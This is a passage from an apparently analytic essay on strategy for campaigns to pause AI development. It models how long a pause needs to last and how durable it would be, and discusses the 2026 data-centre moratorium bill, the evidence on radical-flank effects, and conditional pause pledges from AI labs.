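| Uncertain, averaging 2 years | 19% | 6% | 1.6 times B's |
| Uncertain, averaging 10 years | 4.6% | 2.5% | 2.6 times B's |
| Exactly 2 years | 0% | 5.5% | No multiple is enough |

A is still the better choice when the work takes ten years on average, because governments are five times as likely to adopt it and the work might turn out to be easy. But if researchers need exactly two years, A fails no matter how popular it is.

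That zero slightly understates the case for A because it counts only the research done during the pause. If superintelligence would arrive in 15 months without a pause, and no catch-up surge follows the pause, demanding A succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 8% for B. Renewal also helps A. With the lower breakdown rate of 0.1 after the first year, a 13% chance of renewal is enough for A to match B's 5.5%.

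Durability can also reverse the ranking. If the time needed averages ten years, B beats A when B's breakdown rate is below about 0.08 a year. The *Deal Decline* supplement to Plan A implies a rate of about 0.07 for a well-designed international slowdown, which would put B ahead, 4.8% to 4.6%. So two people who agree on how hard alignment is and how likely governments are to adopt each pause can still have good reason to demand different pauses.

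### Four situations and who is in them

| | Support is fragile | Support lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs a year or two | A short pause or wait that begins soon and ends by itself. Closest: Amodei | A pause that begins at a danger sign and ends when models pass agreed tests. Closest: debaters in 2023 who wanted to pause late |
| Alignment needs many years | The few most durable years on offer, spent on alignment research and inspections. Closest: Carlsmith | A long halt under a treaty, with conditions for restarting. Closest: MIRI and the AI Futures Project |

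If a pause of a year or two is enough and support is fragile, asking for a longer one only gives opponents something to attack. If support will last, campaigners can wait for more informative models. The worst case is needing many years when support is fragile, because every available pause will probably end too soon. Some of the effort should then go into alignment research that doesn't depend on a pause.

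None of these people fits a cell perfectly. Amodei proposed three steps in September: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Evaluators come first because nobody could verify the later limits without them. The plan suits someone who thinks a year or two of slowdown helps greatly and a deal with China may never come. Lifland objects that a purely domestic slowdown can't provide the many years he thinks are needed, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

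The AI Futures Project belongs in the bottom row, but it doesn't assume that support will last. Its demand includes a fallback in case China seems determined to race. This protects against misjudging China, but the plan still starts with a domestic pause, which Washington currently opposes.

MIRI is in the bottom right-hand cell because of what it asks for. Its researchers aren't confident that a halt of decades would hold, but think nothing much shorter would work, partly because some of them don't expect today's researchers to solve alignment at all. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares want people to use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter researchers can work on the problem. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects biological enhancement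 would take more than a decade.

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could keep dangerous AI from being built for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he doubts it could do so for decades because algorithms are so hard to police. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with 10% of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would presumably slow during a pause, so these projects would take longer to catch up, unless AI was doing much of the research.

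He also sees a problem with restarting. To judge whether a country's next model is safe, inspectors may need to see that country's most valuable secrets, and some inspectors would come from rival countries. A treaty that stops all development avoids this problem until someone wants to resume.

Carlsmith offers a test for how long a pause to demand. Each year of delay leaves the world exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. He estimates that these dangers carry a roughly 0.1% chance per year of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and that the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He contrasts this with an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who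 counts only people alive today and concludes that a delay of more than a few years is rarely worth it, even if the initial risk from AI is 99%.

Both calculations depend on how fast the risk falls. In the version of Gan's model where laboratories move their freed chips to safety research, the third year of a pause removes about two percentage points of risk, and the fourth and fifth together remove less than one. On those numbers, someone who cares mainly about people alive today should end the pause after about three years. If safety research is a quarter as productive, each of the first five years easily passes Carlsmith's test.

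The table leaves out critics who oppose any pause. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make alignment research worse by confining it to weak models, so on her view a longer pause would do more damage. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that demanding a pause does harm even if governments never grant one.

### Belief in the danger affects both judgments

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the situation between countries may be more hopeful. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. A country should then race if its rival races, but racing against a rival that holds back raises the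 risk from 10% to 50%, which is unlikely to be worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

Gan's model gives the more pessimistic answer because its governments think a secret advance carries only a 20% risk of catastrophe. If they put the risk at 34% or more, cheating would no longer be in their interest, even without inspectors.

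Evidence that alignment is hard shows that a pause needs to last longer, and it should also help the pause last. If a campaign convinces two governments of the danger, that alone makes their pause somewhat more durable. But it has to convince both, because a government that doesn't believe in the risk will race whatever its rival does. Carlsmith makes this point about his own example.

### The data-centre moratorium

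The American debate about a large demand has centred on one bill. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, which would impose an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres. Sanders's Senate office wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the moratorium would stay in place until national safeguards ensured that AI is safe, that workers share in its gains, and that it doesn't raise electricity prices or harm the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

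Companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, so this pause would slow the growth of compute without halting frontier development. One advantage is that far fewer unused chips would pile up for a catch-up surge, much as in Davidson's suggestion of holding back hardware before software. The pause also has no end date, and most of the conditions for lifting it have nothing to do with alignment. Congress could satisfy those conditions while alignment was unsolved, or keep the pause in place because of electricity prices long after researchers had solved it.

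Six days after the announcement, Leicht (2026) used the bill in *Press Play To Continue* to argue that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. His argument has several steps, and they don't all depend on one another.

Leicht first considers whether the bill could get enough votes. It came from the left of the Democratic party, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley soon expressed sympathy. Leicht points out that ideas shared by the two parties' populist wings, such as caps on credit card interest, have a poor record in Congress, where most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Condemning the moratorium is an easy way for moderates to look serious about AI without seeming hostile to technology.

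Even if a crisis gave the coalition its majority, Leicht expects that the details safety advocates need would be the first to go in a compromise. The coalition's members worry about jobs, electricity bills, inequality and the environment, and nearly all of those interests have stronger lobbies than catastrophic risk does. He thinks legislators facing an election would pass the domestic ban and promise to negotiate the treaty later.

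His main objection is therefore that the second-best version of a pause, in which only the United States stops, is worse than none. Chips, money and talent would regroup beyond the reach of American voters, and the new industry would have learned to avoid democratic governments. A single country that declined to join the treaty could become the industry's new home.

The last step is to consider the effects of a failed campaign, which Leicht fears would drag the careful work on AI policy into presidential politics. He would prefer to start with transparency and whistleblower rules, then build a supervised market for independent auditors, and only then legislate against the specific problems the auditors find. In April he warned more broadly that trying to raise the issue's public profile is a "volatility-raising play", as quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. In the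 terms used for Pauses A and B, public attention might raise both the chance of adoption and the breakdown rate.

### How his predictions have fared

For a few months, events supported Leicht's view. In March, WRTV judged that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill for a moratorium on AI data centers was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, nine of the other 434 representatives cosponsored it. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo reported that the relevant House committee was not considering a moratorium (*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

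Data centres then became an election issue. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026), published after the Democrats won both chambers in November, cites an analysis finding that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster building were the most likely to lose their seats. There were also 41 ballot measures on data centres across ten states. Hawley called for a moratorium in November (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, Newsweek, 2026), and leading and incoming House Democrats followed (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). The demand has plainly not discredited its backers so far, and its adoption is more likely than anyone could reasonably have said in March, though Trump's veto still makes it unlikely before 2029.

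Leicht's argument looks stronger on what the coalition cares about. In March, Sanders's office listed "the future of humanity" among the things the safeguards should protect. The corresponding sentence in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her House office, has "long-term economic and social stability" instead, although her own statement still mentions existential harm. The bills that are advancing deal with electricity. The House passed one that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for their power, and Senate Democrats blocked it in September because they thought it was too weak (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, 2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a broad energy bill that would require data centre companies to pay for their own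 power (Greenwood, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, 2026). A law like that has more than enough moderate support but would give no extra time for alignment work.

One of his premises in March was that the pause movement had no moderate counterpart that could benefit from it. That premise is now out of date. Within six months Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling for a slower pace, and by the end of November he had outlined a law. Amodei gives other reasons for the change, so the campaigners can't simply take credit. But a legislator who wants something milder than a moratorium now has a serious proposal to support.

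His claim that a domestic pause would be worse than none is also less certain than he suggests. It depends on the industry moving abroad quickly, and the export ban, if it survived, would make that harder because American companies design most of the best chips. He is right that supply chains would adapt over time. That makes a domestic halt of several years a poor demand, but it is a weaker objection to a halt of a few months.

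### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Its effect on the movement is positive if it makes moderates look reasonable, and negative if it makes the whole movement look extreme. The evidence comes mostly from environmental protest.

*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* describes a study of Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the blockade. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and supported it more. The change took about two weeks. The study measured responses to a real campaign, but it had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the blockade, so other news could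 explain some of the result.

*The Radical Flank* reports two experiments that avoid this problem, because the researchers decided what each person read. Participants saw an invented newspaper article about a movement that was entirely nonviolent, entirely violent, or mostly peaceful with a violent wing. In Britain, 485 people read about a protest against a university's cuts to sustainable food, and the violent wing made them more willing to join or donate to the moderates. In the United States, 455 people read about opponents of fracking, and the violent wing didn't help the moderates but did reduce support for the radicals.

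All of this evidence concerns radical tactics, whereas MIRI's treaty is a radical demand that its supporters pursue by writing papers and talking to officials. In 2022, the sociologists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effects of radical tactics and radical agendas separately, in experiments on the animal rights and climate movements with 2,772 people. A flank's radical tactics increased support for the moderates, but a radical agenda alone did not. This result, the most relevant for pause campaigns, suggests that demanding a very long pause will neither help nor hurt the case for a short one much among the general public. Legislators may react differently because their opponents will quote the longer demand against them.

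A separate tactic is to ask for a long pause and then settle for a short one. In a 1975 experiment led by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, 17% of students agreed to take young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Among students who had first refused a much larger request, two years of weekly counselling, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. When the experimenter described the larger request but didn't ask for it, 25% agreed. The concession seems to account for most of the effect, so the people who ask for the long pause should also be the ones who offer to accept the short one. The study had only 24 students in each group and involved a small favour, so it is weak evidence about treaties.

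A bit of arithmetic shows how much damage a large demand can afford to do. Suppose campaigners ask for B and fail 90% of the time, after which governments adopt A with probability r. If alignment needs an uncertain time that averages ten years, the campaign succeeds with probability

0.1 × 24.5% + 0.9 × r × 9.3%

When r is 26%, this equals the 4.6% from asking for A directly. So asking for B first is better unless failure roughly halves A's original 50% chance. If alignment needs exactly one year, r has to be at least 47%, which means failure must barely reduce A's chance. People who think the problem is hard can therefore reasonably take risks with their demands that would be foolish for people who think it is nearly solved. Leicht would answer that the drop in A's chance isn't the only loss, because a failed campaign could also hurt the transparency and auditing rules he wants.

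Mowshowitz thinks the 2023 letter was a mistake and said so at the time. But his *On The Adolescence of Technology* also argues that most people who warn about AI have been extremely restrained, and that beyond some point restraint means nobody hears the warning.

A vague demand has drawbacks too. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted more than a thousand signatures partly because it didn't say how much slower AI should go. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, said he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible. The letter is compatible with both positions, but legislators would have to settle the disagreement to put a number in a bill.

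### Pause now, or agree to pause later

Many people who favour a pause in principle would rather wait to demand one. Grace (2026) lists their reasons in *AI pause the case for ASAP*: stronger models would help safety research during the pause, the public might tolerate only one pause, an early one might cause a backlash if nothing bad happened, and current models aren't dangerous yet.

Katja Grace doubts the arguments for delaying a pause. She argues that governments can't stop development at exactly the right moment, that it continues while they debate, and that by the time everyone is sure the models are dangerous, it will be very late to start. She expects that pausing once would make a second pause easier, since the machinery would exist and people would have seen it work. She also argues that much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and that a successful pause would change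 that feeling.

Her readers' best objection was that a first attempt helps only if people think afterwards that it went well. One commenter doubted that the 2020 lockdowns had left governments readier for the next pandemic. Another commenter thought a badly designed early pause, such as one that let China catch up, was about as likely to prevent a later pause as to encourage one. A reader also cited Washington's recent controls on Anthropic's Fable model as a sign that governments can restrain domestic laboratories quickly when they want to. That weakens the case for stopping American companies early as a precaution, but not the case for starting talks with China, because those talks would take much longer.

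By a rough estimate from Gan's growth law, a one-year pause starting now would delay a superintelligence 15 months away by about six months, while the same pause starting a year from now would delay it by about ten and a half. Waiting therefore gives more expected delay only if the later pause's chance of adoption is at least 57% of today's. That seems optimistic, since AI would be worth far more by then and laboratories could be weeks from superintelligence. If it arrives even three months earlier than forecast, the later pause may come too late. The chance to study stronger models is a better reason to wait.

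Campaigners can also ask for an agreement now that takes effect later, either on a fixed date or when AI reaches a capability threshold. A fixed date is easy to check, but it gives laboratories a reason to train as much as possible before it arrives, as the nuclear powers rushed to test weapons before their 1958 moratorium. A capability threshold avoids this rush, but it needs a trusted measure and somebody to apply it.

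A request that is easier for companies to grant is a conditional promise, in which each commits publicly to stop if its rivals verifiably do the same. Some have come close. Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined. An organiser of street protests, commenting on Grace's post, says that Anthropic made a similar statement after one of them, but gives no public evidence that the protest caused it. Such promises are easy to make while nobody else has stopped, so campaigners should ask for details that would make them binding, such as a start date a few weeks after the last rival signs and the name of the inspector. A few weeks is long enough to shut down training runs in an orderly way and too short for companies to gain much by rushing.
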